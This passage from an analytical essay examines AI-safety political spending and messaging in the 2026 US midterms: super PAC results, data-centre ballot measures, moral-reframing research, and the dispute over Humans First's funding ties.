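Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's. NDTV Profit counts 41 winners among the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed (at least 85%, with two races still undecided) and ten among Public First's 17 (59%). But Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway, so its win rate is weak evidence of whether the money helped.

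The network's riskier choices did badly. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whom Trump had picked. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In western Montana, the network's $877,000 in advertisements helped Aaron Flint beat Al Olszewski by 30 points in the Republican primary. Flint lost to a Democrat in November, despite another $590,000 from the network.

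Public First could claim two prominent winners, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. It did worse with Republicans, several of whom lost. Among smaller groups, Tomorrow Together's candidates won all six races in which it spent money, and all five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed lost. They came from both parties and included Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

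Donors can't be sure that the candidates they support will share their views on AI regulation. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats it supported, wants federal guardrails and said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

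### Data centres, Trump or AI safety

Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Some people think voters were angry about data centres, others think they were judging Trump, and others think they wanted safer AI.

Trump's unpopularity is the easiest explanation to defend. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* also mentions anger over the cost of living and the war in Iran. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*, "We ran on affordability. We won on affordability." He had good reason to mention AI if he thought it had won the election.

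Republicans backed by the two networks also provide a rough test of whether voters rewarded support for AI safety. If voters did, Republicans backed by Public First should have won more often than those backed by Leading the Future. But Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either side lost in the closest races. There were too few of these candidates to rule out a small benefit from supporting safety, but their party seems to have mattered much more than which AI donors backed them.

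The evidence on data centres is better because people voted on them directly. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local measures. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* gives a later count of 44 out of 45 in ten states. The group isn't neutral, since its political arm sponsored SB 1047, but these are official results and the two counts are close. NDTV Profit gives a similar figure of 43 cities.

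Measures tend to reach the ballot where a company wants to build or where opponents are already organised, so the record of 44 out of 45 doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. It also doesn't show how Republicans and Democrats voted, though local results could help with that. If a county voted 60% Republican and 65% for restricting data centres, and everyone voted on both, at least 25% of its voters (60 + 65 − 100) must have voted Republican and for the restrictions. That is more than two-fifths of its Republican voters.

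People who oppose a data centre may have no opinion about whether AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that the campaigns were mostly about noise, the environment and electricity bills. It adds that local restrictions won't stop AI development, because companies can build elsewhere and researchers can improve models without more computing power.

Advocates of AI safety have put more emphasis on an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Two-thirds of voters also said AI would do society more harm than good. But the 56% figure combines AI with data centres, and voters could name as many factors as they liked. More voters named corruption, the cost of living, Iran and immigration enforcement. The figure also includes anyone who voted for a candidate because they wanted the jobs a data centre would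 bring.

Politicians clearly thought data centres were the better subject. According to ynet, no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned them between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Another 387 attacked the big technology companies directly. Perhaps the best evidence that people voted on catastrophic risk is the Senate win in Michigan of Abdul El-Sayed, who favours pausing AI development. But a Democrat who opposed a pause might have won there too, since Democrats also took a Senate seat in South Carolina that year.

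The results distinguish opposition to data centres from voters' verdict on Trump, because residents voted on data centres without having to choose a party. But they don't show how much of either reflects support for AI safety. A referendum on safety tests for advanced models, or a comparison of many Republicans in similar districts who differed mainly on AI, would come much closer to isolating that support.

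The election may well make AI more partisan among politicians anyway. Miller and colleagues quote Greg Casar saying that the new Democratic House majority must protect people from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promising the industry many subpoenas. Republicans may start defending AI companies simply because Democrats are investigating them.

### Whether safety money could backfire

Leicht worries that safety donors will make this worse. Employees of the leading AI companies will soon become very rich when their companies sell shares to the public, and many of them care about AI safety. He thinks their money could do a lot of good, for example by helping presidential candidates of both parties find policies they can defend in 2028. But only a few organisations in Washington are ready to receive it, and they use mostly the same tactics. If the money visibly goes only to them, he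 expects it to alarm opponents, look suspicious and perhaps make the subject toxic.

Leicht's main example is the campaign against Trahan. The safety groups have bet that public concern will keep growing and bring them a better deal, so they attack weaker deals early. They have also allied themselves with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists who would never trade away state laws for rules on advanced AI. Leicht accepts that both choices are reasonable, but he fears that a politician who cares about AI safety and disagrees with the coalition on another issue will see what happened to Trahan and stay quiet. He wants donors to fund several groups with different politics, so that such a politician has a group to turn to.

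Leading the Future's experience suggests he is right about visible money. It spent $8 million against one assemblyman, made him nationally famous and lost two of its most important donors. The safety side could be attacked over its money too, since its biggest known donor is Anthropic. Trump's allies already favored the charge that AI safety is a rich faction's lobby, and a network that outspends its opponents will find that charge harder to answer.

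The safety groups also have a good answer. If they had stayed out of the campaign to avoid attention, every legislator thinking of copying Bores would have seen $8 million spent against him and nobody defending him. Their bet on waiting also looks better than it did when Leicht wrote, because voters have since become more worried about AI and Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November. The comparison with Leading the Future is imperfect too, because the industry was spending against public opinion. Most voters in both parties tell pollsters they want more regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear those voters much more than pro-AI money.

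That answer addresses the threat from the industry better than the threat of partisanship. Public First set out to support both parties, but the Republicans it backed did worse than the Democrats, so its allies in the new Congress are more heavily Democratic than the candidates it chose. If next year's donors fund only winners, their support will shift further toward Democrats without anyone deciding that it should. Following Leicht's advice would mean funding Republican groups and candidates who disagree with much of the current coalition, including some who would accept preemption.

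## Whether a different message or messenger changes the response

If safety donors funded Republican groups, as Leicht advises, those groups would need a case for AI safety that their supporters could accept. Even the devoted parent in William Thibeau's Compact essay *Misanthropic Altruism* has a good reason to want safe AI, because a system that killed everyone would kill that parent's daughter.

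The argument for AI safety measures has one moral premise, that people should protect the lives of those they have duties to. Almost every ethical system accepts this, whether it starts from family, nation, God or individual rights. Most of the dispute is about the factual premise, that AI might kill those people and that affordable measures could make that less likely.

The case for preventing catastrophes can be made to a strict nationalist by counting only the benefits to Americans alive today. Suppose a law reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 10,000. With about 340 million Americans, that would save 34,000 American lives on average, nearly as many as die on the country's roads in a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million in assessing safety rules, so the law would be worth about $440 billion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley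 made a more careful version of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), and concluded that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention. The one in 10,000 figure used here is invented, though, and a sceptic would challenge it first.

The Pentagon has pledged that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country", according to Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. An advocate who argues that AI safety would protect American lives doesn't need to dispute that pledge.

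### What effective altruism's premises add

Longtermism and cosmopolitanism still affect how much people should give up for safety. A disaster that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive. Extinction would kill them too, which makes it only about 1% worse if only living people count. A longtermist thinks it is vastly worse, because the survivors could have had descendants for millions of years. Someone who drops longtermism loses the main reason to treat extinction as a special category, and might sensibly spend more on guarding against pandemics that would leave most people alive.

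About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million deaths that could have been prevented. If only people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion). If future generations also count, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Two people who agree exactly about the danger could therefore disagree about a pause because only one of them counts future generations.

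A nationalist who ignores foreigners would still think it bad if everyone died, but might accept risks that an impartial person would not. If America wins a race to build powerful AI, Americans get most of the benefits, while about 96% of the people who might die are foreigners. Nationalists can still care about the future, especially their own grandchildren's, so a conservative case for safety can include people who aren't yet born.

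### Values, trust and evidence

A contributor to the EA Forum modelled persuasion as a combination of temperament, values, trust and evidence. Listeners don't have to trust the person presenting a policy if they can check the evidence themselves. They usually can't when the policy is complicated, so they rely on trust, which depends partly on whether the speaker seems to share their values. On this model, utilitarians could be right about both ethics and the policy, explain their reasons honestly, and lose support because the explanation shows how much their values differ from their listeners'.

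The contributor recommends moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from the audience's values instead of the speaker's. For example, someone who worries about national security may support renewable energy because it makes the country less dependent on foreign fuel. On this view, longtermism is a poor political argument, even if it is good philosophy, because people who won't cut emissions for their own grandchildren are unlikely to do it for people living thousands of years from now.

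Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer did the best-known experiments on changing the message. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), some participants read about the harm people do to nature, and others read about pollution contaminating water, air and bodies. Conservatives tend to care more about purity than liberals do, and the message about contamination largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

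In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and conservatives to write one that would persuade liberals to support making English the official language. Only 9% of the liberals and 8% of the conservatives appealed to the other side's values, yet such appeals worked better. For example, conservatives supported universal health care more after reading that uninsured people spread disease than after reading an argument about fairness.

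Later results vary. In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023), Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and found that a candidate with left-wing economic policies gained support by talking about patriotism, family and tradition. But Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016) that presenting climate policy as good for health, the economy or the community did little to increase support for it. The two results are compatible, because the 2016 study tested appeals to practical benefits rather than moral values. Neither study closely resembles a real campaign, in which a president may be telling the same voters that the danger is a hoax.

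### Messages about AI

Advocates who recommend particular messages about AI tend to rely on polls and their own meetings. *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports that lawmakers were receptive to a safety research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that arguments about national security and technological supremacy consistently appealed to conservatives. These are impressions from one group's conversations, and nobody gave a comparable set of lawmakers a different argument.

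The message may also affect which policies its audience supports. A senator who funds safety research to keep America's technological lead has a reason to oppose anything that slows American companies down. If advocates won support with that argument and later wanted a pause, opponents would use the same argument against them.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi reported that David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action on AI even after hearing about the risk from China. Support can apparently withstand one of the accelerationists' best arguments, though the finding doesn't show that any safety message increased it. Shor also found that 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime.

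According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests starting with worries such as jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, which can lead people to think about losing control of AI. Safety advocates have long feared that everyday concerns would instead push extinction risk out of legislation.

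Only a randomised test could show whether arguments about national security, children, religion or extinction narrow the partisan gap.

### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

In September 2025 Miller told a conference of national conservatives in Washington that artificial superintelligence would ruin things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many who worked for the Trump administration.

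Miller kept the part about extinction short because he had found that many people thought it too speculative or distant to worry about. He spent most of his time on what would happen if humanity survived and the companies got what they wanted. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the Bay Area, and that AI would take every job, so husbands would stop being breadwinners. Artificial companions, he said, would make real partners seem dull, and people would worship a machine. He also compared self-copying AI systems to immigrants who never assimilate, and accused the administration of guarding the country's physical borders while leaving its digital ones open.

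A listener could share these objections without caring about foreigners or people in the distant future. But many of them would also apply to AI that was perfectly under control. A listener who worries mainly about left-wing AI tutors might be satisfied with a conservative one, and not support the worldwide halt to superintelligence development that Miller wanted.

His reply to the argument about China was closer to the usual case for AI safety. He said that if a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it, America and China are racing off a cliff, and neither would gain by secretly continuing. This argument assumes that neither country could control what it built, so someone who thinks America could control its own superintelligence still has a reason to race.

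Miller thought the talk went well. He got good questions and an interview with Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*, although a friendly reception doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. An argument that suits the audience's values can still fail if it gets a fact wrong. One reader, who was somewhat sceptical about extinction, was glad Miller had given the talk but disputed his claim that people who know more about AI expect doom more. The reader pointed out that thousands of well-informed people build AI for a living, and that people who are already worried may be the ones who study the arguments. Miller then narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risks and safety.

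Miller also called the industry "aggressively globalist" and described its developers as liberal atheists who take LSD at Burning Man. A commenter questioned how this language sounds to a globalist. In *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, Miller answered that AI safety should not belong to either side and advocates need different arguments for different people. He would talk to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and to liberals about economic inequality.

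That works better in private meetings than in a speech that anyone can read online. Suppose a widely shared speech in Miller's style raised Republican support for regulation by four points but lowered Democratic support by three. The 13-point gap that Navigator Research found in October 2026 would shrink to six, but total support would rise by only half a point if the parties were equal in size.

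Effective altruists disagree about whether to court conservatives. One participant in *Should we try harder to appeal to conservatives?* argued that past attempts had attracted people obsessed with race and IQ instead of ordinary Trump voters, and that even a few such people drove others away. Another guessed that many on the left already thought of the movement as conservative or neoliberal. A third said that hardly anything on 80,000 Hours' list of urgent problems, which includes AI, nuclear weapons and great-power war, is a left-wing cause. They blamed recruitment through friends and suggested talking to College Republicans and Christian groups.

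### Humans First and the charge that it is a front

Humans First was an attempt to change the messenger. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026. It launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right. Allen, who had discussed the idea with the Center's leaders since the previous summer, became a senior fellow.

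NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting that month of about 75 people in a Manhattan church. Half an hour after it began, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, attacked the group on X as "a censorship power play". X counted more than 21 million views of the post.

Sacks was sharing *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by its publisher, Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel argues that because conservatives distrust effective altruists, whose donors he describes as Bay Area progressives, the movement built a group that didn't look like its own. He thinks it recruited Allen to make censorship acceptable to the right. Schachtel has an interest here too, since he advises Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council campaigns for Trump's AI plan.

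He is right about where Humans First came from. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated it, and the Center gave it a start-up loan. Kremer said in the summer that the group had not repaid the loan, and she wouldn't say how large it was. Open Philanthropy gave the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Brendan Steinhauser, the former Tea Party organiser, says people at the Center asked him who could lead the conservative half, and he recommended Kremer.

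The evidence that effective altruists control the group is much weaker. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he hadn't donated to the Center for several years, and that Humans First was separate by the time she joined. Nobody has produced evidence that the Center or Moskovitz chooses the group's positions, though a separate organisation can still depend on its lender. The Center itself said that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. Allen denied that anyone had used him. Even Schachtel accepts that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine.

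Schachtel makes a related charge about the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Bannon and Beck signed alongside labour and progressive groups. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes how the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political and community leaders in New Orleans in January to prepare it. The secrecy gave critics something to complain about, but people can attend a meeting someone else paid for and still sign only what they already believe.

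In April, Humans First dropped its left wing and described itself as "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy". Kremer became chair and said the two sides talked to their supporters too differently to share an organisation. Allen left because he still wanted a nonpartisan one. In The Dossier, Schachtel took the change as a confession that the group had never been bipartisan, and predicted that the same donors would now have two groups. He had called the mixed group a disguise, and he now called the conservative one a disguise too. Publishing the details of the loan, the donors and the names of those who control the board would better test his theory.

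In May the group sent Trump a letter, signed by Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies, asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The worry about censorship has some basis, since an approval system could let a government reject a model for the views in its output. But that worry applies regardless of who wrote or funded the letter.

The group's July protests don't settle the matter either. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party organised one of them and that several drew few people. Transformer's reporter met more than 30 protesters in NewJersey, both Democrats and Republicans. None of those interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First, but they were angry about the local data centre. Some progressives had emailed the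 organiser beforehand with worries about the group's right-wing ties, the problem Miller's critic had raised. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it too is connected to the donors in the dispute.

The Center for AI Safety also has ties to Irreplaceable, a newer campaign. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, it launched in August with Jeremy Ornstein, a former Humans First organiser who also works for the Center, as a strategist. It offered student organisers $2,000 a week to help arrange walkouts at more than 100 colleges, and it named no donors. Paying organisers is normal, but not naming donors invites critics to repeat the accusation they have been making for months.

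### Choosing an argument and pretending to believe it

People can choose which of their reasons to give without lying, and they often do. A doctor urging a smoker to quit may mention the smoker's grandchildren instead of national death rates. An effective altruist who first worried about AI because of future generations, but who also believes it endangers American children and cares about them, can honestly give a Republican that second reason.

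A participant in *Should we try harder to appeal to conservatives?* pointed out that an effective altruist might want to preserve a tradition because it makes people happier, while a conservative values the tradition for itself. They can support the same bill, but the effective altruist shouldn't claim the conservative's reason, because he would be lying. People already distrust utilitarians who accept harm for a good cause, and catching one in such a lie would increase that distrust.

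As a small example, Miller said in his speech that people should treat the builders of superintelligence as "apostates to our faith". A religious listener could easily have taken "our" to include Miller, who apparently isn't a Christian. He could instead have warned that AI threatened his listeners' faith, and lost almost nothing.

Someone who makes only true statements but leaves out their main aim is harder to judge. An advocate might ask a senator to require safety tests for the sake of children while hoping that the tests will lead to a worldwide pause, and the senator would probably want to know about that hope. Spitfire News describes a real case in which a shared phrase hid different aims. Progressives and conservatives both supported the Kids Online Safety Act as a way to "protect kids", but Marsha Blackburn, its Republican co-sponsor, strongly hinted that she wanted to keep children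 away from information about being transgender.

Sincere conservative messengers don't have to profess values they don't hold. Steinhauser understands the Tea Party, and Kremer likes Trump. But an audience can't tell from their sincerity who funds them. Kremer says she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a few months before the interview, which is plausible because very few Americans had. She could still have said how much the Center for AI Safety had lent her group.
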